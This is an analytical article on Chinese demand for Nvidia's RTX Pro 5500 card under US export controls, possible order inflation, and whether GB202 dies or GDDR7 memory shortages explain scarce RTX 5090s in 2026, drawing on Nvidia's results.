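Chinese companies want the RTX Pro 5500 largely because they can buy it legally. Of Nvidia's data-centre chips, the US bars exports to China of the B300, a Blackwell chip, and reviews exports of the older H200 case by case, with conditions. In February 2026 the US government was willing to let ByteDance buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted a requirement to check its customers so that China's military could not use the chips, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). A month later, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that officials were considering a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company.

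The RTX Pro 5500 falls below the level that triggers such controls, according to Europa Press. Nvidia probably designed the card around the limit on memory bandwidth. Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm, wrote in 2025 that Nvidia had intentionally set the bandwidth of the RTX Pro 6000D at 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under a US limit of 1.4 terabytes a second introduced that April. Nvidia lists the same bandwidth for the RTX Pro 5500.

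A market-research firm's account is not an official rule, but Nvidia's other products fit it. The RTX 5090 D reached China in January 2025 with 1,792 gigabytes a second. The D V2, which came four months after the reported limit, has 1,344. Nvidia's choice of parts for the RTX Pro 5500 points the same way. On GB202 cards, each memory line carries either about 25 or 28 gigabits a second, and the bus is 384, 448 or 512 bits wide. Those options give six possible bandwidths, in gigabytes a second:

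| Bus width | About 25 gigabits per line | 28 gigabits per line |
|---|---|---|
| 384-bit | 1,198 | 1,344 |
| 448-bit | 1,398 | 1,568 |
| 512-bit | 1,597 | 1,792 |

Of the six, the RTX Pro 5500 has the highest bandwidth below 1,400, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the limit did not exist. Cards may also have to meet limits on more than bandwidth, since Nvidia had already slowed the AI calculations of the original RTX 5090 D to satisfy earlier rules.

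In November, Washington tightened other routes to Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent the chips in foreign data centres, but Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's partners now faced a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese use. On the black market, the price of a B300 rack had reached $2.8 million. A week later, the Commerce Department issued interim rules on foreign use of advanced American computing (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). On 26 November, Nvidia was reported to have stopped AI chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, where data centres now need export licences (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*).

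These measures probably increase demand for the RTX Pro 5500, because a company that can no longer rent computing power abroad has more reason to buy a card it can install at home. They also show that Washington is willing to close gaps in its export controls, and a lower bandwidth limit could suddenly end sales of the card in China.

Beijing could end the trade too, and it has intervened before. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). It later asked some companies to pause H200 orders while it decided how many Chinese chips they must buy alongside them, according to Capital Brief. Beijing seems to be tolerating the RTX Pro 5500. Three smaller Chinese companies publicly announced purchases between 9 October and 26 November,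 which they probably wouldn't have done if the regulator had forbidden them.

### Good for running models, poor for training them

The RTX Pro 5500 suits the buyers' plans to run trained models, which engineers call inference, because it has plenty of memory, though its bandwidth is only moderate. Yicai Global's *Tansun Surges on News of Deal to Purchase 20,000 Nvidia GPUs* (2026) puts the bandwidth at 1,395 gigabytes a second, slightly below Nvidia's figure, and compares the card with the H100, an older data-centre chip whose bandwidth is about 3 terabytes a second. With a 70GB model, a single user would get at most 20 words a second from the RTX Pro 5500 and 43 from the H100. Even 20 words a second is faster than most people read, and one pass through the model's parameters can serve many users at once.

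Weimob, a Chinese company that provides software and marketing services to merchants, is a typical buyer. According to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026), it plans to buy about 5,000 cards to generate images and short marketing videos, and to lease out any capacity it doesn't use. Many such jobs fit on one card, so the cards rarely need to exchange data.

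Training a large model is different because the cards work on it together and have to share their results after every step. Nvidia's large servers connect their chips through NVLink, which carries 450 gigabytes a second in each direction on an H100. GB202 cards lack NVLink and have to use PCI Express, the ordinary connection inside a computer, which carries about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction.

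Suppose each card spends half a second calculating and then sends 16GB of results. The RTX Pro cards would take 0.25 seconds to send them over PCI Express, and so spend a third of their time waiting, compared with 0.04 seconds and about 7 per cent for H100s using NVLink. Good software can reduce the waiting by sending results while the next calculation runs. The gap widens when a model needs thousands of cards, so Chinese AI companies would still prefer a B300.

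### How inflated the orders may be

A company that needs 10,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to order 100,000. If every Chinese buyer had allowed for a delivery rate of 5 to 10 per cent, orders for six million cards would reflect a need for only 300,000 to 600,000. The projected deliveries of 700,000 cards would then be enough for all of them.

That extreme case is unlikely, because every buyer would have had to guess the rationing correctly and multiply its order by ten or twenty. The total was also still about six million two weeks after Reuters published the 5 to 10 per cent figure, even though buyers trying to beat the rationing could have ordered more in that time. But there are good reasons to think the true need is well below six million.

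One reason to suspect that the orders are inflated is how quickly demand appeared. In 2025, before Beijing intervened, several companies indicated that they would buy only tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000Ds. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026) reports that Chinese companies thought the card too expensive for its performance, and according to Stan, they were also hoping for better chips. The RTX Pro 5500 performs about as well as the 6000D. Part of the increase in demand is real, since the price of the discontinued 6000D has reportedly doubled in China, but orders a hundred times larger are hard to explain unless they are somewhat inflated.

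Some buyers also seem to have ordered more than they can easily afford. The game publisher Yoozoo agreed to buy RTX Pro 5500s for 4.225 billion yuan, three times its 2025 revenue, while holding 1.179 billion yuan in cash, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *A Chinese Gaming Giant Has Less Than $165 Million in Cash* (2026). It plans to pay with cash, bank credit and leasing, and is counting on the cards arriving in stages. Tansun, a financial software company, ordered 20,000 cards. 财联社's *A股公司购买2万张英伟达GPU，最新回应* (2026) put the likely cost at more than 2 billion yuan and Tansun's cash at the end of June at about 508 million. Tansun's shares rose by 12 per cent on the day it announced the deal, so a company can benefit for a while from announcing an order even if the cards never arrive. Four days later, Tansun warned in a filing that deliveries might be late or smaller than planned.

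Tansun also leases computing power to large internet and AI companies. If one of its customers has also ordered its own cards, the six million may include the same demand twice.

The price gives buyers another reason to order more cards than they need. Yicai Global found the RTX Pro 6000 on Chinese shopping sites for the equivalent of $18,379 to $21,816 and estimated that the RTX Pro 5500 would sell for about $12,000 to $18,000. If that estimate is right, anyone who gets the 5500 for $11,400 could resell it at a profit. Fewer companies would order it if the price were high enough to balance supply and demand.

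Electricity is an obstacle. At up to 600W each, six million cards could draw 3.6 gigawatts, the output of three or four large nuclear reactors, not counting the rest of the servers or their cooling. China can generate that much, but buyers would still need to build or find data centres.

The next table shows how far the six million orders could fall before they only matched each estimate of supply.

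| Estimate of supply | Cards | Orders could fall by |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's worldwide maximum for 2027 | 3,000,000 | 50% |
| One buyer's projection to the end of 2027 | 700,000 | 88% |
| 10 per cent of Chinese orders | 600,000 | 90% |
| 5 per cent of Chinese orders | 300,000 | 95% |

The first row is the least favourable test because it assumes that nobody outside China buys any cards. Even then, only half of the orders need to be genuine. In the second row, which is probably more realistic, only one in eight or nine does. China will have few cards at first, even compared with the orders announced by much smaller companies. Yoozoo's contract would cover roughly 35,000 to 53,000 cards at Yicai Global's estimated price range. With Tansun's 20,000 and Weimob's 5,000, the three companies want 60,000 to 78,000 cards, at least as many as all Chinese buyers expect to receive by about February.

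Payment terms would be a better test of how serious the buyers are. When Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s and Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock, it demanded the full price in advance and allowed no cancellations or refunds, according to Reuters' *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*. If the RTX Pro 5500 orders carry similar terms, most are probably real, because few companies would pay in full for chips they didn't want. The six million figure probably includes many cards that buyers won't end up buying if they can cancel for free.

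ByteDance stockpiled Nvidia chips in 2025 because it feared that Washington would cut off supplies, according to Liu in *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*. An RTX Pro card bought for a stockpile takes a GB202 die away from gamers even if the card is never used.

### Buyers outside China

There is much less public evidence of demand outside China, and most of it is indirect. The steep rise in the RTX Pro 6000's US price suggests strong demand, although a cut in supply would also have raised it. Nvidia describes a growing business market in its annual report, but this is weak evidence because companies have good reason to be optimistic about their own prospects.

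American and European companies also have less reason to want the RTX Pro 5500, because they can legally buy the faster RTX Pro 6000 or, if they have the money and can wait, data-centre chips. Until 2026, orders for professional cards evidently did not use up Nvidia's supply of GB202 chips. A complete shift to RTX Pro therefore probably depends on China, and a decision by either the American or the Chinese government could remove most of the reason for the shift.

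China doesn't appear to be receiving many of the dies yet, since about 60,000 cards in four months is only 15,000 a month. If Nvidia really did move its whole GB202 supply to professional cards in October, and that supply isn't very small, most of the dies must be going into other RTX Pro models, cards for other countries or stock for 2027. Otherwise, Nvidia is short of the dies or the memory to go with them, and professional buyers had less to do with October's empty shelves than the leak implied.

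## Whether chips or memory are short, and what Nvidia supplied first in 2026

Memory was clearly scarce in 2026, and Nvidia's management blamed the AI boom for much of it. There is far less evidence that GB202 dies were scarce. But a memory shortage alone can't explain why gaming cards would run out first, because RTX Pro cards need the same type of memory and much more of it. Most likely, memory limited how many cards Nvidia could make, and Nvidia favoured the products that earned it the most.

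### A year of reported cuts

Leakers had predicted cuts to GeForce for most of a year before October. In the table below, MEGAsizeGPU's January claim comes from HWCooling. *Nvidia reportedly has no plans to release new RTX 50-series Super GPUs* (Bithrey, 2026) summarises the February leak from The Information, a technology news site. TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored to halt RTX 5060 production* relays the spring claims of Moore's Law Is Dead, a YouTube channel that cited three unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware quoted the February warning by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia (2026) announced the May milestone.

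| Date | Report or announcement | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nvidia will cut GeForce output by 30 to 40 per cent in the first half of 2026 (Board Channels) | Leaked | Outsiders can't check |
| January 2026 | Card makers are getting 15 to 20 per cent fewer chips | Leaked | Outsiders can't check |
| February | Nvidia has shelved the RTX 50 Super cards for 2026 to put AI chips first | Leaked | No Super card by mid-November |
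| February | Gaming supply will be "very tight" for a couple of quarters | Official | The RTX 5090 was still scarce in autumn |
| Spring | Nvidia is pausing almost all RTX 50 production until at least the third quarter | Leaked | Exaggerated, at least for the RTX 5090 |
| 31 May | Vera Rubin, the new data-centre platform, is entering full production and will ship in autumn | Official | Shipments began in August |
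| 10 October | All future GB202 dies will go to RTX Pro | Leaked | Disputed |
| 16 October | The RTX 5090 continues, but supply is somewhat constrained | Official | Some shops had stock in November |

The leakers' clearest success was their prediction about the Super cards, which were planned updates to existing GeForce models. MEGAsizeGPU had made the same prediction in January. It is one of this leaker's few claims that outsiders can check, although others were already reporting it.

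The spring prediction is harder to judge. Moore's Law Is Dead said the RTX 5090 would soon be "unobtanium". The card disappeared from many American shops, but not until September. Nvidia was apparently still selling kits for it in May, when it reportedly raised their price by $300. The channel's sources also expected a price rise of about 30 per cent "imminently". Kits reportedly went up by 20 to 30 per cent in July, so that forecast was roughly right but early.

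One of those sources, a board partner, said Nvidia was effectively selling it kits for only four models, none of them the RTX 5090. If so, at least one company had lost its RTX 5090 kits months before Nvidia introduced the RTX Pro 5500 and before anyone reported the huge Chinese orders. The refusal of orders in October would then continue an older policy that the Chinese orders could not have started.

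Huang had said supply could improve by the end of the year, but in August Nvidia told investors that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. That warning covered the whole company, not GeForce in particular.

### Whether data-centre chips take GB202's factory capacity

GB202 probably competes with some of Nvidia's data-centre chips for production capacity at TSMC. The 4N process for GB202 and the 4NP process for the B200 both belong to TSMC's N5 family, so TSMC can presumably make both chips with much the same equipment. Vera Rubin's main processor uses the newer N3 generation, so it doesn't directly take wafers from GB202.

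Nvidia was still early in its move from Blackwell to Vera Rubin in autumn 2026. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Much of the rest still came from Blackwell, and some came from networking equipment. As Blackwell sales decline, TSMC should have more room for GB202, but not all of the freed capacity will be available, because TSMC has been converting some N5 equipment to make N3 chips.

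A shortage of N5-family wafers would give Nvidia good reason to cut the RTX 5090. Suppose three-quarters of the large dies on any wafer are usable. A wafer then gives about 52 GB202 dies, or about 47 data-centre dies of roughly GH100's size, enough for 23 B200s with two dies each. Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell data-centre chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At those prices, one wafer could support the following sales:

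| Product | Chips or cards per wafer | Price | Sales per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 52 | $1,999 | $104,000 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 52 | $11,400 | $593,000 |
| B200 | 23 | $30,000–40,000 | $690,000–920,000 |

The comparison is rough because two of the prices are for finished cards and the third is for a data-centre chip. Still, the gaming card is far behind the B200, while the professional card isn't very far from it. If wafers were scarce, Nvidia could cut RTX 5090 production sharply and still have reason to make RTX Pro cards.

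Early in 2026, Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 “SUPER” GPU Delay Linked To 3 Factors* cited industry sources who said that AI chips for data centres were getting priority on production lines. It also linked the delay to memory and the lack of competition from AMD. However, this was a leak about the Super cards and contained no figures for GB202 wafers.

The B200 also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which GB202 doesn't. HBM consists of memory chips stacked and connected vertically. In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the B200's two processor dies and its HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring. GB202 is a single die on a conventional base, called a substrate, and its GDDR7 memory chips sit around it on the card's circuit board.

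A shortage of HBM or advanced packaging would therefore limit B200s but not directly limit GB202s. It could even increase GB202 supply, because Nvidia gains little from making more data-centre dies than it can package. Nvidia might do better to order GB202 wafers instead and sell the chips as AI cards that need neither HBM nor advanced packaging. It could then supply more RTX Pro cards without diverting any dies from gaming cards.

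GB202 needs a substrate, ordinary packaging and testing, and some of those may also be short. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, a reprint of Nvidia's November release, lists plans to expand manufacturing with six suppliers, including Ibiden and Unimicron, which make substrates; Amkor and Siliconware, which package chips; and King Yuan, which tests them. Nvidia wouldn't need these plans if it had plenty of spare capacity, but the release doesn't connect them to GB202.

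### How AI servers make graphics memory scarce

The evidence of a memory shortage is much better. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, finance chief Colette Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices were heading even higher into the next year. She said the scarcity was "driven in large part by the AI buildout itself".

AI servers mostly don't use GDDR7, but their memory competes with it for factory space. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, graphics memory and ordinary computer memory, which are all types of DRAM. A new DRAM factory takes years to build, so in the short run a maker can produce more HBM only by making less of the other types.

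HBM also uses more factory capacity per gigabyte, about three times as much as DDR5, the ordinary memory in PCs, according to Micron. If a company that makes DDR5 on 100 wafers a month switches 30 of them to HBM, those 30 wafers hold only as many gigabytes as ten wafers of DDR5. The company's total memory output falls by 20 per cent, even though it processes the same number of wafers.

One Vera Rubin rack has 72 main processors with 288GB of HBM each, or 20,736GB in total, as much memory as 648 RTX 5090s. If HBM takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as DDR5, making the rack's HBM uses as much capacity as making enough DDR5 for about 1,900 of those cards. The number is probably lower for the GDDR7 they use, because graphics memory takes up more space per gigabyte than DDR5. The rack's other processors also need ordinary low-power memory, which adds to the demand.

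The memory shortage affects Nvidia, which is also helping to cause it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, the company had committed by August to buying up to $160 billion of memory, including a supply agreement with SK Hynix. At July prices, the GDDR7 for three million RTX Pro 5500s would cost $5 billion to $6 billion, less than 4 per cent of that sum. Nvidia could easily afford this memory but may not be able to get it quickly, especially if its suppliers are busy making the HBM that Nvidia also ordered.

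The shortage is costing Nvidia money too. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 per cent in the quarter to October, and the company expects 71 to 72 per cent in the next one. On forecast revenue of $130 billion, that drop would reduce the quarter's gross profit by about $3.6 billion to $4.9 billion. Nvidia blamed the fall it forecast in August on rising component costs, above all for memory.

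Little public data on GDDR7 itself is available for autumn 2026, and the best price figures are still those from July. The only November evidence is Lilly's report that Nvidia scrapped the 24GB RTX 5080 because GDDR7 was too expensive. This is believable because, at July prices, eight 3GB chips would have cost $480 to $560, about half the 16GB card's $999 list price.

The same memory prices don't explain why Nvidia would drop the RTX 5090. The card's memory costs about 16 per cent of its list price, and the RTX Pro 5500's memory costs 15 to 17 per cent of a price of $11,400, so expensive memory is a similar burden on both in proportion to price. If Nvidia stopped making only the gaming card, the reason would have to be that it couldn't get memory for that card or preferred to use the memory or the dies elsewhere.

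### Micron's choice

Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand, but keep shipping Crucial products until February 2026. Nvidia has the same incentive as Micron to favour AI customers.

Buyers of Micron's Crucial memory can switch to other brands that work just as well in a PC, but gamers can't buy an equivalent to the RTX 5090 from another company. Micron also gave up a whole brand, while Nvidia would be dropping or rationing one model in a line it wants to keep. Nvidia therefore has more reason than Micron to avoid a formal announcement, which makes Micron's decision a weak guide to what Nvidia has done.

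### What each shortage would mean for RTX Pro cards

An RTX Pro 5500 has 84GB of memory, 2.6 times as much as an RTX 5090. Each one Nvidia makes means one fewer RTX 5090 for gamers if only dies are scarce, or 2.6 fewer if only memory is scarce.

| RTX Pro 5500s made | GDDR7 needed | RTX 5090s lost if only dies are short | RTX 5090s lost if only memory is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 5.0 million GB | 60,000 | 157,500 |
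| 700,000 | 58.8 million GB | 700,000 | 1.8 million |
| 3,000,000 | 252 million GB | 3.0 million | 7.9 million |

The first two rows are roughly what Chinese buyers expect by February and by the end of 2027, and the third is the reported worldwide ceiling for 2027. The last column assumes that suppliers can switch freely between 2GB and 3GB chips, but switching takes time.

Three million RTX Pro 5500s would almost certainly need far more memory than Nvidia has ever put into RTX 5090s in a year. Nvidia's gaming products brought in a record $16.0 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, according to TechSpot. At the estimated original kit price of $1,000 to $1,500, 7.9 million RTX 5090s would have accounted for $7.9 billion to $11.8 billion of that. Few gamers can afford Nvidia's most expensive card, so it is very unlikely to have made up half or more of the company's gaming sales.

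If RTX 5090s instead made up a fifth of gaming revenue, at $1,250 each, Nvidia would have sold about 2.6 million. Their dies would be enough for 2.6 million RTX Pro 5500s, but their memory for fewer than one million. Unless Nvidia found more memory, a complete shift would leave more than 1.5 million dies unused.

A pure memory shortage would therefore hold back the professional cards too. The small first deliveries to China are consistent with this, since 60,000 cards need almost 1.7 million 3GB memory chips. But new products often start slowly for other reasons, including testing and assembly, so the deliveries don't prove that memory was the limit.

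The launch of the RTX Pro 5500 also suggests that some memory was still available. Nvidia introduced the 84GB card in September 2026, when it was already warning investors about memory, so it presumably expected to get enough 3GB chips for a product at that price. If Nvidia could get memory for its most expensive cards, it had to choose which other cards would go without.

HWCooling wrote in January that Nvidia was reportedly favouring the most expensive GeForce card at each memory size, such as the RTX 5080 over the cheaper RTX 5070 Ti, which also has 16GB. Asus said publicly that it had not stopped making the RTX 5070 Ti and that memory supply was limiting availability. If Nvidia applied the same rule to GB202, it would probably choose RTX Pro cards, which seem to earn it more per gigabyte at the estimated kit prices.

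In November, Nvidia was reportedly bringing back the 16GB RTX 5080, which uses eight 2GB memory chips. Two of these cards need as many memory chips as one RTX 5090, and have almost the same total die area (756 square millimetres against 750) and total list price ($1,998 against $1,999). If Nvidia were short only of 2GB chips, it would have little obvious reason to revive the RTX 5080 while refusing all orders for the RTX 5090, especially with the RTX 5090 selling at several times its list price.

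Nvidia can also sell the RTX 5090's GB202 die in a professional card for $11,400 or more, while GB203 goes into much cheaper products. The pattern therefore fits a shift of GB202 dies better than a simple shortage of memory. However, the revival of the RTX 5080 and the refusal of orders are known only from leaks, and smaller dies have a better yield, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### What Nvidia's results reveal

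Nvidia published its latest results on 17 November, for the quarter that ended on 25 October. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists $60.1 billion from the largest cloud and internet companies, $47.5 billion from other data-centre customers and $8.2 billion from Edge Computing.

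Nvidia's Edge Computing segment includes both GeForce and RTX Pro workstation cards, along with chips for cars, robots and game consoles. Nvidia used to report gaming, professional graphics and cars separately but combined them in April 2026, according to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment*. In August, Andreadis (2026) pointed out in *NVIDIA's Q2 2027 financial report doesn't mention GeForce RTX or Gaming* that the company's report didn't cover how gaming was doing. If Nvidia moves a GB202 die from a gaming card to a workstation card, the sale is still counted under Edge Computing.

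Nvidia recalculated earlier quarters to match the new categories, which makes it possible to compare them:

| Quarter ended | Data Center | Edge Computing | Edge share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $5.8 billion | 10.2% |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | $5.8 billion | 8.5% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $6.4 billion | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $7.2 billion | 7.5% |
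| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $8.2 billion | 7.1% |

Edge Computing grew by 42 per cent in a year when Nvidia was reportedly keeping GeForce short of chips. Professional cards may explain much of the growth. After the July quarter, Nvidia attributed it to "strong sales of Blackwell workstations", partly offset by slower consumer PC sales, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says it would be making a whole lot more money*. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Moves Gaming Segment Under “Edge Computing”* had reported the same pattern for the April quarter.

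This is the closest Nvidia's accounts come to showing a shift from gaming to professional cards, and it began well before October. But Nvidia attributed the weak consumer sales to high memory and PC prices putting buyers off, not to a decision to supply fewer chips. Revenue is also a poor measure of the number of cards, because the RTX Pro 6000's price nearly doubled between 2025 and August 2026. Nvidia could have earned much more from workstations without making more cards.

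The last separate figures show a similar change. Gaming revenue fell by 13 per cent between the October 2025 and January 2026 quarters, to $3.7 billion. In its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, Nvidia attributed the fall to lower stocks at shops and distributors after the holidays, and warned that supply constraints would hurt gaming from then on. Combined revenue from professional graphics and a small line for other products, calculated by subtracting gaming and cars from the Edge Computing totals, rose from about $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion in the same period.

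That increase in the professional line includes sales of the DGX Spark as well as cards, and the Spark may account for a good part of it. The Spark is a small desktop AI computer that doesn't use GB202, and Nvidia had started shipping it in the October 2025 quarter.

Nvidia's purchases show its priorities more clearly than its sales do. Fortune (2026) put its supply commitments, which are agreements to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, at $50.3 billion before the January quarter. They reached $279 billion by July and $390 billion by October. In August, Kress called them essential for Vera Rubin in 2026 and 2027. Nvidia has not said how much of the total is for GDDR7 or GB202 wafers.

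Even data-centre customers can't get everything they want. Kress said in August that these customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's revenue doubling in the following fiscal year, but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70 per cent. When an analyst asked what the key constraint was, Huang mentioned demand, land, power and the need to plan years ahead, but didn't single out chips or memory. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying, "Our entire supply chain is challenged". This supports Fisher's claim in October that the shortages went beyond Nvidia's gaming cards.

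By November the outlook had improved a little. Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned that month, raised the growth forecast to about 75 per cent and said supply agreements ran to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. That growth doesn't necessarily mean more RTX 5090s. If Edge Computing and data centres both grew by 75 per cent, Edge Computing would add only about $6 billion a quarter and data centres about $81 billion.

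The Information's figures help explain why Nvidia would serve data centres first. It put the profit margin at 65 per cent on AI chips and 40 per cent on gaming chips, according to Bithrey. These figures probably include research and other running costs as well as production costs, because the 65 per cent is close to Nvidia's operating margin of 67 per cent for the October quarter.

Nvidia's accounts may become more useful in 2027. Sales of three million RTX Pro 5500s a year at $11,400 each would bring in about $8.6 billion a quarter, more than all Edge Computing revenue in the latest results. Even 700,000 a year would add about $2 billion a quarter. Increases of that size would be easy to see if Nvidia counts the cards as workstation products.

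Nvidia might count the cards under Data Center instead, since Chinese companies plan to use them to run AI models for customers. Its forecast for the quarter to January assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, although buyers there expect their first cards in that period. Nvidia may have left the cards out because it classes them as workstation cards, or because the sums are too small to matter. Even the 60,000 cards buyers expect by about February would bring in about $0.7 billion, roughly half a per cent of a $130 billion quarter.
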